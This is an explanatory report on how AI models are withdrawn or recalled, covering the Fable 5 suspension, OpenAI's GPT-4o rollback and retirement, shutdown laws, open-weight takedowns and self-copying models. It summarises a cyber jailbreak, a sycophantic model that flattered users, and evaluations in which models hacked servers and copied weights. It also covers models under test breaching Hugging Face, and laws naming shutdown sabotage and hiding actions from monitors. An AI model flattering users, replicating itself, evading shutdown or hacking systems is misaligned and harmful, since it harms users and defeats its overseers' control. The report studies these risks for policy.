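Every other Claude model stayed available, including Opus 4.8, then the most capable one outside the Mythos family. Some organisations also kept access to Mythos Preview, an earlier version of the withdrawn models. Since April, Anthropic had given it to roughly 200 organisations, which had used it to find thousands of software vulnerabilities. Cisco and the security company Dragos publicly confirmed the continued access, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*. The EU's cybersecurity agency, which Anthropic had invited to join the programme, learned that it would not get access.

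The order apparently did not cover the preview, which is older than Mythos 5, according to heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*. That would explain why the preview stayed available, but not why only some organisations kept access to it. The Next Web found it unclear how Anthropic was choosing them. An order that names particular models can leave a similar one running under another name.

The shutdown cut off users' access to the model, but Anthropic evidently kept the weights. Neither of its statements mentions deleting them, and it could hardly have trained a replacement in 18 days. It probably also kept running the model internally, because during the suspension it trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that checks conversations and blocks dangerous ones), and government researchers tested the safeguards with and without the classifier.

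### Was the order justified?

Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). An administration official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. Other reports, collected in Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), mentioned concerns about unauthorised Chinese access. Officials also thought Anthropic had been too quick to dismiss the warning. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order "would have never happened" if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

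Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow. As the company understood it, the technique was to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Anthropic said the flaws it found were minor and that other public models could find them too. If that was enough to recall a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", Anthropic argued, no leading developer could release anything. The company's later tests supported its position. In one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every other model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

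Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but outsiders also thought the government had overreacted. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who said the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government in an open letter to lift the restrictions.

The rebuttal deals well with this particular jailbreak but less well with the broader fear. A foreign intelligence service might find a better jailbreak, and Anthropic thought it likely that someone would eventually find a universal one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic had also spent months describing Mythos as too dangerous for general release. In a post quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus argued that a company that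 keeps presenting its product as a weapon should expect a government to believe it eventually.

Anthropic's new classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also rejected harmless coding requests more often. It did little about jailbreaks that nobody had found yet, so if those were the government's concern, it is unclear what had changed by 30 June.

### OpenAI undoes an update in a day

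Developers also withdraw models on their own initiative. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that some expert testers had thought the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because its measurements and a small user trial looked good.

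By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours because, OpenAI said, it had to keep the service stable. Free users had the old version back by Tuesday morning and paying users were due to get it later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

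About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, and none had to install anything. The rollback took longer than the withdrawal of Fable 5, probably because OpenAI had to replace one model with another while people were using it, which is harder than refusing requests. OpenAI also had an earlier version to return to, so its users kept their service and lost only the update.

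### The slow retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI had a harder time retiring the whole model. When it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users without a transition period. Thousands complained, and by that Sunday the chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to bring it back, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that all paying users could select GPT-4o again by 13 August, less than a week after its removal.

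*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English #keep4o posts from those days. About 27% expressed an attachment to the model, often as a friend or companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. One user who ran a creative business called the loss without notice "a huge blow". The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who use a protest hashtag are not typical users, so the percentages can't be extended to ChatGPT's users in general. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts over eight months and found that many also questioned whether the newer models were an adequate replacement and whether OpenAI had handled the changes reasonably.

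When OpenAI tried again, it gave users notice. On 29 January 2026 it announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day and OpenAI had built some of the warmth that people liked into newer models. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that losing GPT-4o would frustrate some users. The percentage was small partly because free users could no longer select the model, and 0.1% of the 500 million weekly users of April 2025 would still be half a million people. More than 21,000 people signed a petition to save GPT-4o, according to *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* (Small, 2026), but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. It also faced several wrongful death lawsuits that mentioned the model, which suggests that the users most attached to a model may include some whom it harms.

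Even then, OpenAI had removed GPT-4o only from ChatGPT. Businesses could still build products on it through OpenAI's programming interface (API), and Microsoft Learn gives a separate schedule for Microsoft's cloud. The table combines that schedule with dates from Wu, OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* and OpenAI's list of planned shutdowns.

| Date | Where GPT-4o stopped, or is due to stop |
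|---|---|
| 13 February 2026 | ChatGPT, for most users |
| 17 February 2026 | The API's copy of the latest ChatGPT version |
| 31 March 2026 | Standard deployments of two older versions on Microsoft's cloud |
| 3 April 2026 | Custom chatbots that businesses and universities had built in ChatGPT |
| 14 January 2027 | The remaining dated versions in OpenAI's API |

If OpenAI keeps to the last date, 17 months will have passed since it first removed the model. Some customers may be able to keep using it after that by paying for dedicated servers. The delay exists because OpenAI normally gives customers months of notice to test a replacement, not because of any technical limit. Its policy allows a faster timetable when safety or compliance requires one.

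### Switching a model off and destroying it

Both companies ended access but kept the weights, which is why Fable 5 and GPT-4o could return. To destroy the weights instead, a developer would have to delete them from every server that runs the model, from backups and from its cloud partners' data centres, and no outsider could easily confirm that it had deleted every copy. A company or court that later decided the shutdown had been a mistake could not reverse it.

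Keeping the weights is risky because anyone who controls them can restart the model, including a thief who copies the file or the developer, if its managers change their minds. This hardly matters for a model that people find annoying or outdated. If investigators thought the model itself was dangerous, they would have to weigh the risk of a restart against losing their best evidence of what went wrong. The developer could keep one copy offline under strict control and delete the rest, but it would have to find every other copy first.

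### Who may order a shutdown?

The government's authority for the June order was doubtful. Lutnick relied on a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department control exports of emerging technologies, and an expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. Other specialists pointed out that a hosted model normally stays where it is while foreign customers use it remotely, and that the export regulations don't control remote access. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter Rep. Liccardo's office sent to Lutnick on 18 June, described the action as apparently a significant new application of export controls. Anthropic complied and negotiated, and the controls ended after 18 days.

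A month later Representative Ted Lieu proposed a more explicit power in the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives. An incident at OpenAI that July prompted calls for the bill, which would give the power to the secretary of homeland security, acting through the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA. Companies would have these duties only if both chambers of Congress passed the bill and the president signed it.

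Companies under the act would have to be able to do four things:

- stop the model from running (the bill's term is "stop inference");
- end users' access to it;
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk;
- shut the system down.

When writing the detailed rules, the secretary would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the system, disabling one of its abilities, or moving services that depend on it to an earlier version. OpenAI voluntarily took the last of these steps in its 2025 rollback.

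The secretary could issue an emergency order after determining, in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, that a "covered incident" had occurred. One kind is unintended behaviour by an AI system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The other kinds, which require no minimum harm, include sabotaging a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding an ability or action from a monitoring system, and any "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. Read literally, this last kind might cover a coding assistant that tampers with a test to make its work look successful. Incidents during structured safety testing don't count, and the response must be proportionate, which should prevent the more unreasonable uses of the power.

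The June order would probably not have qualified, because the bill's covered incidents all concern what an AI system does, and the government was worried about what foreign users might do with one. The bill would therefore add a second route to a shutdown alongside export controls.

Its default definitions cover large providers of hosted services. The system must have taken more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at American cloud prices. The company must offer it to others through a hosted service or similar interface and, together with its affiliates, must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The definitions would exclude a company that only publishes weights and, arguably, a model that its developer uses only internally. They might also exclude a new model until it had a year of revenue, depending on how officials define a single "technology".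 The secretary would have to revise the definitions within 90 days and every year after that, taking into account how developers make their weights available.

A company that received an order would have to carry it out, preserve the weights and operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm compliance to the secretary. It therefore could not destroy the weights, at least at first. CISA would then have to verify compliance through an audit, operating data, an inspection or some other forensic review. This would improve on most earlier software shutdowns, where the public had to rely on the word of whoever carried them out.

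The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but it would have to stay shut down in the meantime. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. Fines for violating the emergency provisions could reach $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations. At that rate, a company that only just met the revenue threshold would owe a full year's revenue after 25 days. But defying the order for a month would cost at most about $600 million, a small sum for a company like Anthropic, which investors valued at $965 billion in May. The government could also seek an injunction, which would probably worry such a company more.

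### Recall powers in the European Union

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to request that the provider of a general-purpose AI model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it, where necessary and appropriate. If the provider fails to comply, the Commission can fine it under Article 101 up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, these powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties they enforce. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to meet those duties.

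The Commission can first open a structured dialogue with the provider, which normally gets at least ten working days to respond before a decision unless the matter is too urgent. For a hosted model, a recall would in practice mean ending access in Europe. Blocking users by location is easier than checking their nationality, since an internet address gives a fair idea of where they are. But people could get round the block with a VPN while the model stayed available elsewhere, as they did with TikTok in India.

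### Should governments have this power?

A developer may not want to withdraw its model. Anthropic declined to pause before the June order, and it had strong commercial reasons to keep its new model on sale, including a planned stock market listing. It might have been right about the risk, but a company in that position is a poor final judge of its own product. Anthropic says that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". This power is unusually easy to use on a hosted model, because officials can deal with a few companies and don't have to alter private people's computers, which the FBI had to do to remove malware.

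The same episode provides the strongest evidence against such powers. The administration had been fighting Anthropic for months over military uses of its models, and the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk in March, so some observers suspected that the order was a punishment. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the order was based on a risk evaluation, but confirmed that other departments had not reviewed it, according to S&P Global (2026). Representative Gregory Meeks objected that the government was making major policy through private letters to single companies. Representative Keith Self asked whether Congress should scrutinise the agency's policies instead of funding more enforcement, and Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation meant more national security.

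This power can also affect companies that never receive an order. In late June 2026 OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). "Companies will not screw with the White House," one person familiar with the matter told Axios. Whether such deference is good depends mostly on how well officials judge risk. Shutdowns can also harm customers. Organisations that used the models for cyber defence lost a tool overnight, and a shutdown will do more damage as more hospitals, banks and utilities come to depend on a particular model.

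Much of the disagreement is about how to combine speed with fairness. Lutnick could act within a day of Amazon's warning partly because he consulted so few people. The ten-working-day European procedure would have kept Fable 5 online until late June, unless the Commission invoked urgency. Lieu's bill would require the company to shut the model down first and appeal afterwards. That is easier to defend for a hosted model than for most of the products in this history, because the developer can switch it back on if the order was a mistake. But this approach would need a quick and honest review, and the bill gives the first review to the official who issued the order.

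## Can an AI model be recalled after its weights are published?

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 in an evening because every copy that customers used was on its own servers or its partners'. A developer that publishes a model's weights can still take down its own download page, but it cannot remotely disable the copies people already have.

### Why published weights have no off switch

A weights file does nothing until a separate program loads it and carries out the calculations. Users choose that program, and several good ones are free. Any licence check would have to be built into the program, as the expiry date was built into Adobe's Flash Player, so users could avoid the check by switching to a program without one. The model also runs without an internet connection and never contacts its developer, so the developer can neither send it a command nor count the copies. The defenders fighting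 Conficker could at least count infected machines as they checked in.

Copies also change as they spread. People often compress a model by storing its numbers less precisely, so it fits on a cheaper computer, or fine-tune it by training it further on their own data. Either step changes the file, so a website that searches for the original's exact fingerprint will miss the new version. Names change too, sometimes for innocent reasons. In April 2024 the hosting company OctoAI offered Microsoft's WizardLM 2 as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned" because it expected to keep replacing the model with better ones.

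Developers also cannot rely on safeguards to limit what these copies do. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone with the weights can easily switch off a separate filter, and can fine-tune the model to remove safeguards trained into it.

### Four attempts to take a model back

Developers have tried several times to withdraw weights that were already public. Most of the copies in the table were on GitHub, a site for sharing code, or Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models.

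| Model | How long the developer offered it | Copies that remained |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (Meta, 2023) | About a week, to approved researchers, before it leaked | A file-sharing link and public uploads |
| WizardLM 2 (Microsoft, 2024) | A few hours | Re-uploads, and a modified version still on offer in 2026 |
| VibeVoice, larger version (Microsoft, 2025) | About nine days | Re-uploads, compressed and converted versions |
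| Mage-Flow (Microsoft, 2026) | About a week | Re-uploads and converted versions |

Meta offered LLaMA's weights only to researchers, under a non-commercial licence, on 24 February 2023, and a week later someone posted a link to the whole package on the message board 4chan, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people download pieces of a file from one another, so Meta had no central server to close. Users also put copies on ordinary websites, where Meta could demand their removal. VICE's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that one GitHub user's copy had gone offline and that Hugging Face's chief executive had warned people not to upload the weights.

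Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), sent to GitHub on 20 March, named one repository (a project's folder on the site) and alleged that most of the copies other users had made of it also infringed Meta's rights. GitHub applied this one notice to the original and its copies, 403 repositories in all. But the model had leaked more than two weeks earlier, and the notice could not affect files on people's own computers. In June two US senators complained to Meta that the model was now "available to anyone, anywhere in the world", according to *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse* (2023), published by Senator Josh Hawley's office. The following month, Meta released the weights of its next version, Llama 2, to the public.

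Microsoft acted much faster with WizardLM 2. Its researchers in China published the model in mid-April 2024 and deleted it within hours because they had forgotten to test whether it produced toxic content. Microsoft required its Deployment Safety Board to approve models before they were published, according to a report excerpted on Slashdot. The team apologised on 16 April and said it was completing the test quickly, Android Authority reported. Several people had already downloaded the model, and they reposted it to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. More than two years later, Featherless, a company that runs open models for customers, still listed a modified version. Nobody had shown that WizardLM 2 was dangerous, so hosts had little reason to refuse it.

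Microsoft removed part of its VibeVoice release in response to actual misuse. The model turns a script into up to 90 minutes of speech, and its documentation warned that people could use it for impersonation and fraud. Microsoft released it on 25 August 2025 and a larger version the next day. By 4 September, Microsoft had removed the code and the larger version, and volunteers had made a backup, according to the update log in brenth82's *VibeVoice* (2025). On 5 September, Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) said that people had used the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent" but did not say how.

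A re-upload of the larger version by a user called aoi-ot had about 18,200 downloads within about a week. Other people kept developing the withdrawn model. *VibeVoice 7B GGUF*, by a user called cstr, offers compressed versions, and *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)*, by Bezzam, adapts the model to Hugging Face's own software. A volunteer account called backups keeps spare copies of open models, including files from VibeVoice and a version of DeepSeek's R1. A copy of Microsoft's documentation, *VibeVoice-TTS*, marks the larger version's weights as "Disabled", but Microsoft had disabled only the download link. Microsoft never permanently withdrew the smaller version. Its own page, *VibeVoice*, still offered that version in July 2026 and showed about 35,000 recent downloads.

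The most recent case is Mage-Flow, a small image generator that Microsoft released for research only on 22 July 2026 (Microsoft, *Mage*). Its official pages on Hugging Face had disappeared by about 29 July, according to *Microsoft Removes Mage-Flow Models from Hugging Face*, from the anonymous news digest Daily News. It is unclear why Microsoft removed them. One user had saved the files and uploaded them unchanged, referring people to Microsoft's GitHub page for the code to run them (M-vdBerg, *Mage-Flow*). ChrisColeTech uploaded another set in August (*Mage-Flow*), and the documentation of ComfyUI, a popular image-making program, still linked to a repackaged version.

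Microsoft had released Mage-Flow under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and redistribute the files and has no clause for withdrawing that permission. M-vdBerg cites the licence but also offers to remove the copy if a rights holder asks. Meta had a much stronger legal claim over LLaMA because its licence had never allowed the public to share the weights. A developer that publishes weights under a permissive licence therefore gives up its simplest legal tool for a later takedown as well as its technical control.

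Acting faster would probably not have helped much. ChrisColeTech's Mage-Flow files total 34 gigabytes, which a 100-megabit-per-second home connection can download in about 45 minutes. The model can stay available if even one person who is willing to share it finishes downloading it before the developer withdraws it.

Regulators face the same limit. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores in late January 2025, as Italy's data protection authority was questioning how the company handled personal data. The weights of its R1 model stayed available for download. This mattered little for the privacy concern, because someone who runs R1 on their own computer sends DeepSeek no personal data. If the authority had objected to what the model could do, removing the app would not have solved the main problem.

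### How many copies would a recall have to reach?

Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, shows how large a recall could be. By August 2026, people had downloaded Qwen models more than three billion times, and developers had made over 300,000 derivatives of Alibaba's roughly 460 published models, according to Fortune's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026). Hugging Face alone recorded about 2.05 billion Qwen downloads in 2026 and 151,448 derivatives, according to 王 (Wang, 2026) in *Alibabas Qwen wird zum weltweit meistheruntergeladenen offenen KI-Modell*.

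Three billion downloads could mean many more or many fewer than three billion working copies. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, explain that Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files as a download, including requests from automatic testing systems that may fetch the same small model repeatedly. *Learning From the Best* (2026) likewise warns that the site's counts mix downloads by people with automated calls. The counts also include files that people later deleted. But the count can also be far too low, because a company can download a model once and run it on a thousand servers, and nobody records copies that people share on a disk or get from another site.

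The derivative counts are incomplete too, because they omit versions that their makers kept private. Derivatives can have derivatives of their own. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that 7% of Hugging Face downloads went to models at least two steps removed from the original. Anyone recalling a model would have to decide how much a descendant must differ from the original to count as a separate model. A lightly compressed copy has nearly all of the original's abilities, while heavy retraining could remove a dangerous ability or strengthen it.

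### What takedowns can still do

A takedown still makes a model harder to get, and many people won't look far for it. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the security company 10a Labs, identified 3,471 models on Hugging Face whose makers had deliberately removed the safety training, and 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended such models. About 43% of the applications mentioned one registry that installs a model with a single command, while only 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. The number of applications also grew more in step with the registry's development than with the supply of new models. If application makers mostly take what is easiest to install, removing a model from a few convenient places could prevent a good deal of use.

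Those places are fairly few. Other users had repackaged each of the 3,471 models an average of 2.4 times, mostly in compressed form, and three accounts had produced 52% of the 8,164 repackaged versions. Hugging Face could remove these accounts much more easily than it could find more than a thousand separate makers. One of the three has disappeared from the site, along with its 936 versions. 10a Labs says copies persist elsewhere but does not say how many, so the effect of the removal is unknown. The company's totals are also approximate, because an AI model sorted the files and no person checked its accuracy.

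People can also get around a takedown by moving a model to another site. Civitai, a site for image-generating models, banned deepfakes of real people in 2025. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) cites an investigation that found about 5,000 of the affected models had moved to Hugging Face, whose own rules forbid sexual content made without consent. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that some models that broke platform rules stayed accessible even after removals. A ban by one site therefore restricts access much less than a ban that all the large sites enforce.

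No study appears to have measured how far the use of a model falls after its developer withdraws it. Cloudflare could see TikTok's traffic drop in January 2025 because the app had to look up TikTok's servers. A model on someone's own computer makes no such lookups, and its downloads are spread across copies with different names. One compressed version of VibeVoice had 1,890 downloads in a month in 2026, about a tenth as many as aoi-ot's copy had in its first week or so. Interest may have faded, or people may have moved to other copies.

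Takedowns probably work best on companies. A cloud provider or a bank has lawyers, assets and a public address, and is unlikely to keep running a model after a court orders it to stop. Casper and colleagues agree that ending service can make a model much less accessible. Large models also need expensive hardware, so companies run many of the copies that serve the most people. The copies most likely to survive are held by people who are hard to identify or don't care about the law, and these may be the people a government most wants to stop.

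### Could weights expire or refuse to run?

Some researchers have tried to give developers control over weights that users run themselves. *Taylor Unswift* (2024) proposes publishing some of the weights in a disguised form. Users would keep their data on their own machines, which could still calculate the model's answers from the disguised numbers, but more slowly, by an amount the developer chooses. Even a secure version of this scheme would only slow the copies down, and *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (2025) found weaknesses in it that would let an attacker recover the original weights.

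Cryptography can offer stronger protection. Some methods let a user get answers from a model without seeing its weights, but *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* reports that they take orders of magnitude more time and computing power than running the model normally. They also usually require the developer's computers to help produce every answer. The developer could then stop the model by withholding that help, but users would depend on the developer much as they do with a hosted model.

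An expiry date would be cheaper. The developer could encrypt the weights and supply a program that unlocks them until a certain day. As with Flash, this would stop most ordinary users, including those who were offline. But the program has to unlock the weights to use them, so a skilled person with full control of the computer could probably save an unlocked copy. Tying the weights to approved chips would make this harder, because the key could stay inside hardware that the user doesn't control. In both cases, anyone who obtained an unlocked copy could share it. Neither lock would work on weights that developers have already published.

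Developers can make a recall less necessary by filtering dangerous material out of a model's training data so that the model never learns it, as O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did in *Deep Ignorance*. Retraining can quickly restore an ability that a developer has suppressed, but a user would have to teach a filtered model the missing knowledge from scratch. *Deep Ignorance* reports that filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, though it also removed many harmless documents. Results elsewhere have been mixed, and one team found filtering ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss. Filtering is also less suited to preventing hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues think that someone with enough data and training could undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make this require a lot of both.

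### Should irrevocability count against publishing?

The case for open weights is strong, partly because of the same lack of control that makes a recall impossible. A hospital or foreign government with its own copy of a model cannot lose it to an order like the one that shut down Fable 5, whether the order is sensible, mistaken or political. The supplier also cannot raise the price or, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, retire the model.

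Published weights also let outside researchers examine a model's internal workings and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same version. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) cites arguments that widely available weights promote competition and transparency.

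The argument for caution is that a developer that holds back a safe model can publish it later, but one that publishes a dangerous model can't take it back. Safety testing therefore has to be better for an open release than for a hosted one, where the developer can respond to what testers missed. OpenAI could undo its GPT-4o update, as Casper and colleagues point out, but not its release of gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month. Testing also can't cover everything that users might later add to an open model by fine-tuning it.

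Supporters of open release reply that one more model makes little difference if equally capable weights are already public. That is often true of small models. Withholding Mage-Flow would not have deprived anyone of image generators, and its release probably enabled little harm that wasn't already possible with other models. The argument is much weaker for the first open-weight model with a dangerous ability.

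Developers can reduce the risk by running a model on their own servers first and publishing the weights later. Casper and colleagues recommend research on such staged releases, which let a developer watch for unexpected uses while it can still change its plans. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that leading closed models are less than a year ahead of open ones on prominent benchmarks, so developers of open models can also learn from other companies' hosted models. Waiting is a disadvantage for researchers and for users who want independence from a supplier. For a model that might help someone build a weapon or break into a power grid, a delay of a few months seems worthwhile, because the developer can still switch the model off while finding out what it can do.

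## What would stop copies of an AI model running on unknown machines?

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can still lose control of them. A thief could copy them, or a foreign government could obtain them and refuse to give them up. The model could also copy its own weights to another computer while working as an agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself. As with copies of an open-weight model, the developer would have no channel for disabling these copies. To stop them, someone would have to find the machines they run on or cut off something those machines need.

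The main obstacle depends on who holds the copy. Police can arrest a thief and seize the hardware, but they have to find it first. A government's large data centres are easier to locate, but foreign courts can't force the government to close them, and the shutdown powers proposed in the United States for hosted models wouldn't apply there either. A model that has copied itself may be running on the servers of a company that doesn't know it is there and would switch it off if it did.

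### Can models copy themselves?

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simplified versions of the steps needed to copy themselves to other machines, such as passing identity checks for financial services and buying computing power from a cloud provider. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives results for 11 of these tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worst at installing themselves on a new machine and keeping access to it. AISI thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing.

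Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities, then tested hacking and copying together in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). It told models to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, copy a model's weights to it and start the copy. Excluding runs in which it refused, the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B produced a working copy of itself in 16 of 48 attempts (33%). Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of its runs, while Opus 4, released nine months earlier, succeeded in 6%. The Claude models had no access to their own weights and copied a Qwen model's instead, so their results measure skill at the task and don't show that a Claude model could escape from Anthropic.

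In a further trial, Qwen3.6-27B began on a machine in Canada and spread to others in the United States, Finland and India. Each new copy made the next one without human help. Making the three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, about 54 minutes each.

These conditions favoured the model. Each server had a single, simple flaw and none of a company's usual defences, and the researchers told the model which machine to attack. Air and colleagues think finding suitable machines would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory, since a target needs powerful processors as well as a security flaw. In a separate set of runs with a larger Qwen model, the success rate fell from 19% on the first machine in the chain to 9% on the second and 6% on the third. The machines had different flaws, so some of that decline may be because the later ones were harder to attack.

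AI models have become better at hacking since AISI's report. In April 2026 AISI found that two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, could complete a simulated network intrusion from start to finish, according to a study of detecting AI attackers by Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. In July, models that OpenAI was testing got into Hugging Face's production systems. Both events make breaking in look like less of a barrier than it did in 2025, but neither involved a model installing itself on a new machine, the stage where models did worst in AISI's tests.

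A model that can copy itself won't necessarily try. Air and colleagues note that AISI has reported no spontaneous attempts in its tests. Other researchers have provoked attempts by putting models under pressure or telling them that they would be replaced. But a criminal or a government could instruct a model to copy itself, as Palisade did. Since 2024, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has treated agents that gather resources and evade shutdown as a separate class of threat.

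### How much hardware does a copy need?

Suppose the holder of a stolen model stores each of its 753 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) in 4 bits, or half a byte. The file is about 377 gigabytes. To run at a useful speed, the model has to fit in the memory of specialised processors. If each processor has 80 gigabytes, the weights alone need five of them (377 ÷ 80 ≈ 4.7). The model also needs memory for the text it is working on, so the holder would probably use more than five.

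The table compares this model with two smaller ones, also stored at 4 bits per parameter. The times assume the connection runs at full speed.

| | 753 billion parameters | 27 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Size of the file | 377 GB | 13.5 GB | 4 GB |
| Hardware needed | at least five 80 GB processors | one good graphics card | a laptop |
| Time to copy at 1 Gbit/s | 50 minutes | under 2 minutes | about half a minute |
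| Time to copy at 100 Mbit/s | over 8 hours | 18 minutes | about 5 minutes |

The large model could not spread as widely as a botnet can. The four botnets that American authorities disrupted in March 2026 had infected more than three million devices. Three million copies of this model would need at least 15 million processors. Air and colleagues put the price of renting two suitable processors at $5 to $8 an hour, so renting 15 million would cost about $38 million to $60 million an hour, even if that many were available. A thousand copies would need at least 5,000 processors, which would cost $12,500 to $20,000 an hour.

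The owners of this hardware are also more likely to notice an intruder. Someone whose router has joined a botnet may notice only a slow connection, but a company that has paid for a rack of AI processors usually wants to know how busy they are, and a large model would take up most of their memory. Copies of a large model should therefore be fewer and easier to find than infected routers.

A copy of the model that takes 50 minutes to transfer could also reach another country before investigators had worked out whom to contact. One copy can do more damage than one infected router because it can work on many tasks at once.

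Copies that aren't running are much harder to find. A 377-gigabyte file fits on a portable drive and uses no processors or electricity in storage. Even if authorities found and emptied every server running the model, anyone with such a drive could start it again on new hardware. The holder might also use the model to train a smaller one to imitate it. The smaller model would probably be less capable, but it would need far less hardware, so the holder could hide it in many more places.

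### Would one fix stop every copy?

AI agents may behave less uniformly than botnets. Mittelsteadt and colleagues point out that a botnet follows the same steps on every infected machine, so a single patch, or one shared description of the malware's behavior, can stop the whole attack. Researchers who decoded Conficker's list of domain names, for example, could predict which domains every copy would try, although nearly a million machines were still infected six years later. An agent that adapts at each step may behave differently on every machine, so a rule that catches one copy may miss others.

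Palisade's trials support this. The copies moved their weights in several ways and set themselves up differently on different machines, even though their instructions were similar. The remaining signs of their activity, such as large file transfers and busy processors, are routine at any company that works with AI.

Copies that adapt their behaviour still share some weaknesses. They start with identical weights, so a trick that fools one has a fair chance of fooling the others, though this might change if the copies warned each other or someone retrained them. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend building decoy systems to attract AI attackers, which would let defenders study how the agents behave. A large model also still needs several hundred gigabytes of fast memory however it behaves, so defenders may do better to look for the hardware than for the behaviour.

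### How long does detection take?

The July 2026 incident is one example of how quickly a company notices what its own models are doing. The table combines dates from *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026), and *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI says the main attack started on 8 July, while Hugging Face says it started on 9 July.

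| Date | Event | Days from 8 July |
|---|---|---:|
| 27 June | An alert reaches OpenAI, and staff decide not to stop the test | 11 before |
| 8 July | The main attack begins, by OpenAI's account | 0 |
| 13 July | The attack on Hugging Face ends | 5 after |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a break-in | 8 after |
| 19 July | Another alert reaches OpenAI | 11 after |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own models were responsible | 12 after |

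OpenAI therefore took 12 days from the start of the attack to identify the culprits, and 23 days from the June alert, even though it was running its own models and had records to search. Someone looking for stolen copies on unfamiliar machines would not have such records.

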